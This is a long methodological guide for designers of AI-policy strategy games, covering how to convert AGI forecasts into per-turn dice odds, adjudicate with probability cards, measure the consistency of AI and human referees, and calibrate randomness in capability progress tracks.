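With half-year turns, a median forecast of 2 years gives a 16 per cent chance per turn, 6 years gives 5.6 per cent and 24 years gives 1.4 per cent. For medians of more than about three years, dividing 35 by the number of years gives nearly the same percentage. A 16 per cent chance is close to one face of a six-sided die and 5.6 per cent to one face of a 20-sided die, but 1.4 per cent needs percentile dice. Within eight turns, the level would arrive in 75, 37 and 11 per cent of games for the three medians.

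Forecasters usually predict when the first such AI will appear anywhere in the world, so their odds, like those from METR's trend, apply to the frontier as a whole. If four equal companies roll separately, each would have about a 4 per cent chance instead of 16.

### Which milestone?

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will reach the Automated Coder milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software work. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo put his median at mid-2028 and Eli Lifland put his at mid-2030. In a later update, the project reported slightly earlier dates.

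Metaculus, an online platform that combines predictions from anyone who wants to take part, has two much-watched questions about general AI. One asks about "weakly general" AI, and an early version of it, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires a single system that can pass a type of Turing test, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The other question has stricter requirements. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the judge in its Turing test actively tries to expose the machine, and the system also needs robotic skills such as assembling a car from instructions.

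The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). The panel estimated the chance that more than half of its members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year they expect this if it happens. The report defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour.

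The largest of these groups, the 2,778 AI researchers in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), also gave the oldest answers, in October 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review, reports the survey's median dates as 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

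The table applies the formula to these medians for a game that opens in November 2026.

| Source | Milestone | Median | Chance per half-year turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, October 2026 | Weakly general AI | September 2027 | 34% |
| AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | 19% |
| AI Futures Project, Lifland | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 | 9% |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | General AI, with robotics | November 2030 | 8% |
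| AI Impacts | Better than people at every task | 2047 | 1.7% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Panel majority agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 | 1.5% |
| AI Impacts | Full automation of labour | 2116 | 0.4% |

The odds in the top row are about 80 times those in the bottom row, but the forecasters may not disagree much about AI. In a single survey, AI Impacts respondents gave dates 69 years apart for machines that beat people at every task and machines that can do every job, although the first could presumably do the second. Sarma and colleagues add that framing the same definition differently can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

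A designer should look for the forecast that matches the text on the game's level card. If the card reads "AI replaces the laboratory's programmers", the Automated Coder is the right milestone, and the odds are between 9 and 19 per cent. Weakly general AI has the most eye-catching date, but that milestone includes playing Montezuma's Revenge, and an AI could fail at that and still be very good at cyberattacks.

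The forecast and the research roll should refer to the same stage of development. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the moment a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from its deployment in widely used products and its effects on society. A research roll normally decides when the capability first exists. The Institute's panel predicted a later stage, when an AGI would be on sale at a reasonable price and most of the panel would have recognised it. A laboratory could have an AGI for some time before then. Nobody knows how long, so the designer has to guess how much earlier to set the date.

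The Institute's median also applies only if the panel recognises AGI before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80 per cent chance. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore half of 80 per cent, or 40 per cent. It doesn't reach 50 per cent until about 2057, which lowers the odds from 1.5 to 1.1 per cent a turn. These figures are approximate, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

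Some forecasts estimate something other than the probability of the event. The post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* discusses a question put to the same panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The question asked what percentage of panelists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid". Suppose a forecaster sees a 20 per cent chance of rapid progress that everyone would recognise, and expects that otherwise 15 per cent of panelists would still call the progress rapid. Her correct answer is 32 per cent, and a designer who read it as the chance of rapid progress would set the odds much too high. The panel's organisers corrected their description of the question but maintained that the problem did not affect their main findings.

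### Why the odds should change from turn to turn

With a constant hazard, the median wait for AGI never shrinks. If it is 20 years at the start of the game, it is still 20 years after a decade of play without AGI. Forecasters may have behaved like this in the past. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis, based on limited data, which found that people tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years in the future regardless of when they were asked. But it is a strange assumption for a game in which companies build up chips, data and methods every turn. If AGI requires some minimum of effective compute, the hazard should rise from turn to turn, as it did for the compute thresholds.

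Uncertainty about the pace of progress makes the yearly odds of AGI fall over time. Someone who thinks AGI will probably come by 2029 or else take decades should lower the yearly odds with each year after 2029 that passes without it. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project also expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in later years, which is another reason for the yearly odds to fall.

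A designer doesn't have to settle which effect is stronger, because a full forecast distribution already includes both. The formula that turned the bell curve for compute thresholds into odds for each turn works for any such distribution. Most forecasters publish only two or three points on the curve, though, so the designer has to fill in the rest. One simple way is to assume a constant hazard between neighbouring points. If the chance that the level has not arrived falls from A to B over a stretch of L years, the odds per turn in that stretch are

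1 − (B/A)^(d/L)

On 26 October 2026 the Metaculus crowd gave general AI a 25 per cent chance of arriving by March 2028, 50 per cent by November 2030 and 75 per cent by October 2036. Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster at the AI Futures Project, gave the Automated Coder a 60 per cent chance of arriving by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035. With his settings, the project's model had produced 70 and nearly 90 per cent for those dates, which he thought was too confident. The expert panel's dates for 25, 50 and 75 per cent were 2039, 2050 and 2065, and the table below multiplies those percentages by the 80 per cent chance of AGI before 2100.

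| Forecast | Stretch | Chance per half-year turn |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, general AI | To March 2028 | 10% |
| | March 2028 to November 2030 | 7% |
| | November 2030 to October 2036 | 6% |
| AI Futures Project, Halstead, Automated Coder | To January 2030 | 13% |
| | January 2030 to January 2035 | 7% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, AGI | To 2039 | 0.9% |
| | 2039 to 2050 | 1.3% |
| | 2050 to 2065 | 1.3% |

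The hazard falls in the two forecasts that put the milestone early and rises in the one that puts it late. For general AI, these changes are small enough to ignore in a four-year game, and a constant 8 per cent is a close approximation. They matter more for Metaculus' question about how long superintelligence will take once weakly general AI exists. This question is unusually convenient for designers because it directly covers the wait between two levels. The median is 28 months, but the middle half of the distribution runs from about 8 to 117 months. This gives odds of 18 per cent a turn at first, 12 per cent later and 5 per cent after the median, whereas a constant hazard would give 14 per cent throughout.

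The median alone can mislead a designer who uses the weakly general question. In late October 2026, the Metaculus crowd gave a 25 per cent chance that such a system would arrive by 23 September 2026, a date that had already passed. Perhaps some forecasters thought that one existed but hadn't been properly tested, or perhaps they hadn't updated their predictions. The designer could start a quarter of games with the level already gained. If the game's story rules that out, the designer has to spread all the probability over later dates, which moves the median to about mid-2028 and cuts the odds from 34 to 18 per cent a turn.

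Most games also have several levels between the present and AGI, and a forecast for the last level limits the odds for all of them. Suppose there are four levels, the frontier can gain at most one per turn, and AGI has a median four years away, close to the Metaculus date for general AI. With six-month turns, the designer needs a 50 per cent chance of at least four successes in eight turns. A spreadsheet's binomial function shows that this requires a 44 per cent chance of success per turn.

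Under this rule the hazard for AGI rises without another table, from zero in the first three turns to 4 per cent in the fourth and about 20 per cent in the eighth. But AGI can't arrive before the end of the second year, even though the Metaculus crowd gave it a 25 per cent chance of arriving within 17 months. The designer can allow for a fast breakthrough by varying the 44 per cent between games.

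### How good have the forecasts been?

Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody can check AGI forecasts yet because none has resolved. The best substitutes are short-term questions about AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute has asked many of them.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions with known outcomes. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to results that AI later achieved.

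| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Four independent events with a 10 per cent chance each would be very unlikely to all happen. These four were not independent, since better language models helped with all of them, but the results still suggest that the forecasters gave too little weight to fast progress in AI. They were not pessimistic about technology in general, since both groups expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to be much cheaper in 2024 than it was, and expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually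 did.

Experts have kept underestimating AI's benchmark scores since then. At the end of 2025, the panel's median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, five years early. A reader of the post objected that this meant solving only 5 of 15 problems, and that earlier models had already solved three between them, so GPT-5.2 had added just two. The set of problems also changes over time. But the Institute will judge the forecast by the best score, so 14 per cent was too low even if GPT-5.2 was lucky.

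A similar thing happened with METR's time horizons in spring 2026. The median expert predicted that the best AI model would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80 per cent success by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

It isn't clear whether a designer should trust domain experts or superforecasters more. The experts did better on the four AI questions above, but the two groups were almost equally accurate over the whole tournament. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that in the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt's forecasting contests, forecasters underestimated benchmark progress and experts underestimated it even more. In the Institute's tournament, individual forecasters did no better than an algorithm that extended the current trend. That favours using trends, where they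 exist, for a game's early levels, as the energy cost forecasts did.

Forecasts of broader milestones have a mixed record, which is a reason not to correct for all this by raising the odds of every level. When The Decoder reported on weakly general AI, the Metaculus crowd expected it in January 2026, but that month passed and the question is still open. In June 2026 the Metaculus median was June 2028, and by late October it had moved almost ten months earlier.

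The forecast for the harder question has also moved in both directions. The Decoder article describes a jump from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year. In early 2025 the median of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030. Sarma and colleagues report that it was around 2033 by early 2026, and it is now back in 2030. A designer who had copied these dates would have set the odds at about 7 per cent a turn, then 5 per cent, then 8 per cent. Since the forecast can move by years while a game is in use, it makes sense to print the date it was made next to the odds.

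### Average the experts or draw one?

In 2025 the Institute's panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave 81 per cent or more, and another quarter gave 30 per cent or less. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty each accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts across all questions. A designer who uses only the median expert's distribution therefore leaves out the disagreement, which is roughly half of the variation.

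More discussion doesn't necessarily remove the disagreement. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model and see the same evidence, but their medians for the Automated Coder are two years apart. They disagree about some of the model's parameters, but according to the AI Futures Project, Lifland thinks the biggest difference outside the model is "a pure vibes-level difference" about how far progress in coding agents will go.

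There are several ways to combine such views, and they give very different games. Suppose one expert's median is 2 years away and another's is 24, both with constant hazards, and the game has eight half-year turns. The 2-year expert expects the level to arrive in 75 per cent of games and the 24-year expert in 11 per cent. The designer could:

- average the two dates, for a median of 13 years, odds of 2.6 per cent a turn, and the level in 19 per cent of games;
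- average the odds per turn, for 8.7 per cent a turn and the level in 52 per cent of games;
- let each table of players draw one expert at random, for the level in 43 per cent of games.

Drawing one of the two experts at random is the only method that gives the average of their odds, 43 per cent. Averaging their dates gives the slow expert too much influence, because the difference between 24 years and 60 hardly matters in a four-year game but changes the average date a lot. Averaging their odds per turn gives the fast expert too much influence late in the game. After seven turns without a breakthrough, the fast expert is probably wrong, and the odds for the eighth turn should be 5 per cent instead of 8.7.

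A designer could get the same effect for one level by putting these falling odds in a single table for every group. With several levels, drawing an expert is better, because experts mostly disagree about the general pace of AI. If an expert who predicts fast progress is right about the second level, that expert is probably right about the third. Drawing one card at the start keeps the whole game fast or slow, much as a single difficulty roll does on a progress track.

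All the cards have to be about the same milestone. A deck that mixed Kokotajlo's forecast for the Automated Coder with a panelist's forecast for AGI would make a difference in definitions look like a difference of opinion. The designer also needs the panelists' individual answers. The panel's dates of 2039, 2050 and 2065 can't be used as three cards, because they seem to describe how uncertain a typical expert is, not how much experts differ from each other.

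There is little basis for giving some experts more cards than others. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks. But the group's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. The median is therefore a good choice for a classroom game with a single set of odds. In an analytical exercise with several tables, drawing expert cards lets analysts see which player decisions depend on the pace. A group that plays only once should learn in the debrief which card it had and what the other cards would have meant.

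### Forecasts that depend on what players do

Players in a strategy game can pause research, fund it heavily or bomb data centres, but most forecasts give a single date that doesn't depend on these choices. The panel and Metaculus forecast what will actually happen, so their answers should already allow for the chance of a war or an international treaty. If a designer uses those forecasts in a game where players can start the war or sign the treaty themselves, the delay is counted twice.

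The AI Futures Project's forecasts avoid this problem. Some of its forecasters had always assumed no slowdown, although its published materials implied otherwise. The project has now decided to base all its forecasts on progress as fast as is technically feasible. The designer can start from the forecast date and add delays when players cause them.

The project's forecast date also depends on its estimate of how much AI speeds up coding now. In the simplest version of the calculation, Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently doubles coding speed, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that companies will have an Automated Coder when coding is 20 times as fast as without AI. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That gives an 18 per cent chance a turn. A METR study he cites found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought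 this was too low. Starting from 1.2, the same calculation gives 33 months, or a 12 per cent chance a turn.

Two other methods, based on time horizons and on the revenue of AI companies, give dates close to the one from coding speed, which makes Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. However, the same few people chose the parameters for all three methods, and they acknowledge they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

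The project can use the full model to estimate the effect of policies that reduce the computing power available for AI development, and anyone can change the model's parameters on the project's website. A designer could run it with and without a treaty and convert both medians into odds. For example, if the treaty moved the median from two years to three, the chance per turn would fall from 16 to 11 per cent.

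These are still the results of one model. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters ask conditional questions, such as how timelines would change under different levels of investment, as the solar surveys did with research budgets. The answers would be easy to use in a game. With a constant hazard, the hazard rate is inversely proportional to the median, so two medians for two budgets give the exponent:

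a = ln(M₁ / M₂) / ln(S₂ / S₁)

If an expert expects a level in four years at today's spending and in three years if spending doubles, the exponent is 0.4.

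## Can players and referees judge the odds on the spot?

Forecasts collected before play can't cover everything that players will try. A company might merge its laboratory with a rival's, or claim that stolen data has let it skip a capability level, and someone has to set the odds within a minute or two. The simplest method is for the referee to name a probability and roll a die, as facilitators of the free-form Intelligence Rising sometimes did. Another is estimative probability, in which each participant states the odds and someone rolls against the combined figure.

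### Hidden cards and a median

Wargamers use estimative probability in matrix games, which have few fixed rules. A player argues that something should happen, the others argue why it might not, and the group judges how likely it is. Tom Mouat's *Practical Advice on Matrix Games* (2020), a guide based on more than thirty years of running them, recommends this method for high-level policy and analytical games.

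After the arguments, each participant picks a probability card from their own deck without discussion, and everyone reveals their cards together. The facilitator takes the median (the middle card) or the mode (the most common one) and rolls percentage dice, so that a 70 per cent chance succeeds on a roll of 70 or less. Mouat avoids the mean because it is slow to calculate. According to Epstein, a later version of the guide adds that the median limits the effect of outliers in groups of fewer than about twenty. It also advises recording the spread of the cards, because disagreement can be a finding in an analytical game.

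Mouat's method relies on the wisdom of crowds, an idea he takes from a popular book by James Surowiecki. A crowd estimates well if its members know different things, don't copy each other and have some way of combining their private judgements. Hidden cards stop a senior officer who speaks first from setting everybody else's number. Mouat also keeps debates short, because too much talk can make a group less accurate. He wants everyone in the room to judge, including people without a role, but suggests that competitive players may have to sit out the vote on their own actions.

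For technical subjects, he allows a panel of experts to set the odds if they can explain their reasons. His case against relying on experts is about conflicts between groups of people, where he cites evidence that role-play predicts decisions better. Whether a new training method will work is a technical question, so it makes sense to ask the engineers in the room about a research breakthrough and everyone about how a rival government would respond.

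Mouat used to prefer a quicker method that would be a poor choice for research. An action succeeds on a total of 7 or more on two six-sided dice, with 1 added for each good argument for it and 1 subtracted for each good argument against. Actions that nobody challenges succeed automatically. With balanced arguments the chance is 58 per cent, which he describes as a deliberate bias towards keeping the story moving. At those odds, reaching a capability level would take an average of 1.7 turns, whether a turn stands for a month or two years.

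### Five people judge a breakthrough

Suppose that, in a game with half-year turns, a company's player claims that a new training method has produced an AI that can do a week of programming without supervision. She argues that her team has already tested the method on a small model. A rival argues that she doesn't have the chips to scale it up. The five other participants choose these cards:

| Participant | Chance of success |
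|---|---|
| Player of the rival company | 10% |
| Machine-learning engineer | 30% |
| Investor | 30% |
| Policy adviser | 50% |
| Player of an allied government | 90% |

The median is 30 per cent, and the cards range from 10 to 90. The facilitator rolls 37, so the research fails. It would have succeeded under the mean, which is 42 per cent. Even if the ally chose 90 just to help a partner, this made no difference, because any card of 30 or more would have left the median at 30. But if the company's own player had also voted and chosen 90, the median of the six cards would have been 40, and her research would have succeeded.

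The facilitator then asks the people with the highest and lowest estimates to explain their reasoning. The ally was thinking of a laboratory demonstration, while the rival was thinking of a product that customers could leave running overnight. The group should settle the wording and vote again before anyone rolls. A wide spread can also mean that one person knows something the others don't, and using the median then discards the group's best information.

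The question also has to specify a time period. Suppose the engineer meant that the method had a 30 per cent chance of ever working. If the player can repeat the claim every turn at the same odds, she has a 76 per cent chance of success within four turns. The facilitator should ask for the chance that the method works by the end of this turn, and shouldn't allow another roll after a failure unless something has changed.

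Cards also limit the odds that people can express. The Game Crafter's *MaGCK Deck 1*, made for this purpose, has cards for 0, 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 and 100 per cent, each with a verbal label, such as "probably not" for 30. Mouat (2025), in *Dice, Risk & Adjudication*, points out that English has no adjective that most people take to mean a 30 per cent chance, so the number should count, not the label. Even so, seven levels may be too coarse. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, used 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to show that rounding numerical odds to match common verbal expressions consistently makes them less accurate.

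Coarse cards distort the odds most for unlikely events that players can attempt every turn. The expert panel's median date for AGI implied odds of about 1.5 per cent per half-year, and the nearest cards are 0 and 10 per cent. Using 0 makes AGI impossible, while using 10 makes it arrive in 57 per cent of eight-turn games instead of 11 per cent. For unlikely events, participants should write a number on a slip of paper instead.

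### Asking the same judge twice

A referee who gives a project 30 per cent today might give it 50 tomorrow. Epstein measured this with AI judges, using the records of nine games of his exercise about the break-in at Hugging Face. The games covered three standards of evidence, each with three sets of dice rolls. A script supplied all 378 player actions. He kept the actions, their order, the arguments and the dice rolls the same and changed only who set the odds.

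His rulebook turns a player's claim of 60 per cent into a target of 9 on the 20-sided die. Each argument in favour adds 1 to the roll and each argument against subtracts 1, up to a total of 3 either way, and resources can change the roll further. He compared four ways of ruling on the same actions:

- the rulebook alone;
- an AI judge that starts from the rulebook's number and may adjust it, with reasons;
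- an AI judge that sets the target freely;
- a panel of four AI models from different developers, each judging freely, with the median deciding.

In one case, a player claimed a 60 per cent chance of success and the die showed 10. Under the rulebook, the target was 9 and the roll gained 2, so the action succeeded. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, using its own judgement, set the target at 12 and added nothing, so the same action failed.

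Epstein then had the same judges rule again on the same actions. The table shows how many outcomes changed.

| Judge | Adjusting the rulebook's number | Judging freely |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Because the roll is fixed, an outcome changes only if the roll falls between the old and new odds, so the share of changed outcomes is roughly the average gap between the two sets of odds. A judge ruling freely moved its odds by about 15 percentage points from one reading to the next, while a judge adjusting a rulebook number moved them by 3 to 6 points. If a referee puts a breakthrough at 33 per cent in one session and 48 per cent in another, the average wait falls from three turns to about two.

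A starting number unsurprisingly makes a judge steadier, as Epstein says he expected. But copying the rulebook doesn't fully explain the steadiness. Gemini kept the rulebook's target in 93 per cent of its rulings and Opus in only 16 per cent, yet Opus was more consistent when it adjusted the number. Replacing one model with the other changed about 3 percentage points more outcomes than re-running the same model did, a difference too small to establish with nine games.

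The panel changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, so the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279. Anyone who checked the panel for bias by counting successes would have found almost nothing wrong. In a race between AI companies, a referee could give one company's breakthrough to its rival without changing the total.

Some of the exercise's conclusions changed too. In the published version, a new generation of AI agents took up its predecessors' work in six of the nine games. Under the panel, this happened in all nine. The finding depended on only 15 rulings, and every judge that ruled twice gave a different number of games the second time. Another finding, that a condition on releasing future agents was adopted in all nine games, depended on 190 rulings. It held on every judge's first run and fell to eight games in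 one repeat. A finding about which company reaches AGI first may depend on one or two rulings per game, so an analyst should count them before drawing conclusions.

The experiment did not support using the panel's spread as a warning sign. Epstein had predicted that the panel would overturn the rulebook more often when its members disagreed, but it did so in 9.1 per cent of cases with a narrow spread and 10.5 per cent with a wide one. In 1,511 rulings, no panel member reported confidence low enough to count as "not sure". Asking two people at a table to explain their cards can still reveal a misunderstanding, as in the example above, but a narrow spread doesn't show that a ruling is safe.

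These results come from one scenario, and many of the actions recur from game to game. There were no human judges. There were also no correct answers to compare against, so the experiment measured consistency, not accuracy. The repeat runs took place six weeks after the originals, and Epstein did not record the model settings, so changes to the models may explain part of the variation. He did not re-run the panel. The preprint hasn't been peer reviewed, and Epstein founded a consultancy that sells exercises like this one. He used Claude to write the analysis scripts and draft the text, although a Claude model was one of the judges.

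The direction of the main result still looks solid. Opus changed more outcomes when judging freely in all nine games, and Gemini did so in six and tied in the other three. The size of the effect for human referees is unknown. Epstein plans to have two wargamers rule on 40 of the actions without seeing the AI's decisions, as a first check on which rulings people find right.

### The referee as the dominant player

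Inconsistent judgments partly cancel out over a game, but the effect of a referee's general outlook doesn't. Downes-Martin argues that adjudicators are "dominant players", and that wargamers are wrong to treat them as impartial controllers. Whoever decides how moves turn out also decides the situation everyone else has to respond to.

A referee's small bias can greatly change the timeline. In the earlier example, AGI is four levels away and a 44 per cent chance of success per turn gives a 50 per cent chance of AGI within eight turns. A referee who thinks AI is overhyped and takes ten percentage points off the chance of success each turn reduces the chance of AGI to 27 per cent. One who adds ten points raises it to 72 per cent. Each ruling would seem reasonable to the players, and they might never realise how much the referee's opinion had affected their chance of facing AGI.

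The most and least generous judges in Epstein's experiment differed by about ten points, giving average chances of success of 77 and 67 per cent. Players put their own chances at 58.5 per cent on average, but the rulebook's bonuses for arguments and resources raised this to 74 per cent. Whoever wrote the bonus rule therefore influenced the game as much as a lenient referee would have.

According to Epstein, Downes-Martin recommends analysing adjudicators' behaviour in the same way as players'. He also thinks a game's most valuable output is the reasoning behind decisions, not the decisions themselves. In a research game, the facilitator can write down the odds and a one-line reason before every roll. If nearly all of a referee's reasons amount to "this is still far off", the participants can discuss that assumption in the debrief.

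### Do people's stated odds match events?

The median of a group's estimates removes eccentric judgements but keeps any mistake that most of the group makes. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) is the best evidence of how common such mistakes are among the kind of people who play policy games. In the study, 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners made 63,130 estimates of the chance that a statement about international affairs was true.

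When officials gave a statement a 90 per cent chance, it was true only 57 per cent of the time. When they gave a 10 per cent chance, it was true 32 per cent of the time. Of these officials, 96 per cent would have scored better if they had made every judgement with less certainty. They were similarly overconfident about current facts and future events, whether they answered in words or numbers. Officials would take more care over a real decision than over a survey, but a matrix game, like a survey, relies on quick intuitions. A facilitator should be especially suspicious when a whole table chooses 90 per cent.

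These figures would not make a good correction table for AI games, because the questions were about subjects such as defence spending and ceasefires, and other groups have made different errors. Participants in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, were only moderately overconfident. Events they gave a 95 per cent chance happened about 85 per cent of the time. A study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts found them too cautious. In the tournament, forecasters of AI benchmarks often gave high scores too little chance. Officials playing a game could easily be too sure both that a claimed breakthrough is real and that AGI is decades away.

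Training seems to help. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* reports that two minutes of it significantly reduced overconfidence, which is short enough to fit in any briefing. Jones (2025), in *Expressing Uncertainty*, describes a quiz from the statistician David Spiegelhalter that a facilitator could use for practice. Players answer each question and rate their confidence from 5 to 10. A right answer at 9 gains 24 points, while a wrong one loses 56. Someone who always claims 9 and is right 57 per cent of the time loses about 10 points a question, whereas someone who always chooses 5, meaning a guess, ends on zero.

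The quiz could also show whether a particular referee is right about 90 per cent of the time when they say 90 per cent, although a score on general knowledge may be a poor guide to their judgement of AI research. Jones has yet to see a game that captures players' uncertainty. The spread of the cards players choose only shows how much they disagree. Five people who all choose 50 could be well informed about a close call or have no idea.

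### What a written base rate adds

The British defence laboratory Dstl often uses matrix games but found them hard to repeat for analysis. Dstl's *Beyond the Matrix* (2023) explains that quick rulings can vary a lot between games and even within one, and that voting with probability cards risks reinforcing group-think. Dstl's wargamers therefore designed Contested, a game with a long list of possible actions and a booklet that gives each one's chance of success. Experts reviewed the odds, and the designers tested them extensively in play. The designers also chose outcomes to steer games towards some situations and away from others, so the odds aren't a forecast, despite the expert review.

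AI games could use a looser version. The designer prints a base rate for each capability level, along with its source and the turn length, and the referee or a median vote can move it by up to ten percentage points for a stated reason. With a base rate of 33 per cent, the average wait for success then stays between 2.3 and 4.3 turns. The base rate can also be 1 or 2 per cent, which a card deck can't represent, though the permitted adjustment must then be smaller. Afterwards, anyone can average the adjustments to see which way the referee leaned.

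However, a base rate can be wrong, and the limit on adjustments can then prevent referees from correcting it. If the right figure is 10 per cent, a referee who can adjust a base rate of 33 per cent by at most ten points can't go below 23. Every session would repeat the error, and their agreement could make the result look reliable. Epstein's experiment can't show whether a base rate is right, because an AI judge can follow a wrong one consistently too.

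Players will also attempt things that aren't in the booklet. If two companies merge their laboratories halfway through a training run, the referee has to choose the closest printed number, and that choice may matter more than any ten-point adjustment. A hidden vote is reasonable in such cases, as long as the result is recorded as the opinion of the people in the room.

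## How much should luck change the result from one run to the next?

A printed base rate sets how often breakthroughs come on average. How far a single game strays from that average depends on how many dice the players roll and whether rivals share them. One guide to how far it should stray is how unevenly AI has advanced.

### Six half-years of AI progress

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. The table shows the highest score among models released by the end of each half-year, based on Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026.

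| Half-year | Leading model at the end | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 0 |
| First half of 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 3.8 |
| Second half of 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 12.7 |
| First half of 2025 | o3-pro | 147.5 | 4.8 |
| Second half of 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 7.6 |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 7.4 |

The gains average 6.0 points and have a standard deviation of 4.3, which is 71 per cent of the average. A designer can choose dice that scatter by the same proportion. If each of n dice succeeds one time in three, the number of successes averages n/3 and has a standard deviation of √(2n)/3. Dividing the second by the first gives the relative spread:

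√(2/n)

This equals 0.71 when n is 4, so four dice a turn match the historical record. They average 1.3 successes, which makes each success worth about 4.5 points on the index. The frontier would not advance in a fifth of turns, as happened in late 2023. In one turn out of nine it would gain 13.6 points or more, slightly more than it gained in the half-year when OpenAI released o1, one of the first reasoning models. If the designer leaves out late 2023, the other five gains are more even, and nine dice a turn match them, with each success worth 2.4 points.

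Both numbers are rough. With only six gains, the 90 per cent range runs from about one die to nine, assuming the gains follow a bell curve. Release dates also matter. OpenAI released o1 on 17 December 2024. If it had waited until January, the gains for the two half-years would have been 6.6 and 10.9 points instead of 12.7 and 4.8, and five dice would match the record.

The scores also contain errors. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159 to 166. Because Epoch AI fits all the models together, scores also move slightly when new benchmark results come in. GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5 in an earlier edition of the data but is 0.8 points behind in the September edition. These errors make progress look bumpier than it was, which is a reason to use more dice.

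A more serious problem is that rolling four identical dice keeps the average pace constant. Epoch AI fits one trend of 6 points a year to ordinary language models and another of 14 points a year to the leading models since September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Gains in the three half-years after o1 scatter by only 23 per cent of their average, which would take about 37 dice to match. Three half-years are weak evidence, but much of the unevenness seems to have come from a single change in how companies train models. A designer could represent such a change with a rare event that raises everybody's pace, and use more dice for the ordinary variation.

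### Surprises that add up

Other technologies have much longer records than AI. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, modelled the falling costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer, as a random walk with drift. In this model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random surprise that later years don't undo. If costs instead varied independently around a fixed trend line, a bad year would not affect later ones. A progress track advanced by dice rolls is also a kind of random walk, since players keep the successes they have rolled.

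The model shows how forecast errors should grow. Let K be the standard deviation of the yearly surprises, m the number of years that the forecaster used to estimate the average pace, and τ the number of years ahead. Leaving aside a correction for not knowing K exactly, the variance of the forecast error is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from surprises that add up. The τ²/m term comes from not knowing the average pace, because an error in the pace repeats every year.

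The formula works just as well in half-years. The six half-years in the table have a standard deviation of 4.3 points. In a forecast for a game of eight half-year turns, the surprises contribute 8 to the bracket and the unknown pace contributes 64/6, or 10.7, which gives a standard deviation of about 18 points. Rolling four dice a turn gives an average gain of 48 points with a standard deviation of only about 12, because the dice reproduce the surprises but not the uncertainty about the pace. That uncertainty accounts for more than half of the variance, and no number of identical dice can represent it.

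The designer can make the pace of research vary from game to game by drawing it once, before play. The average of six gains has a standard error of 4.3/√6, or 1.7 points a turn, and three equally likely cards for 4, 6 and 8 points a turn have nearly the same spread. The players can roll four dice in every game, with the card setting whether each success is worth 3, 4.5 or 6 points.

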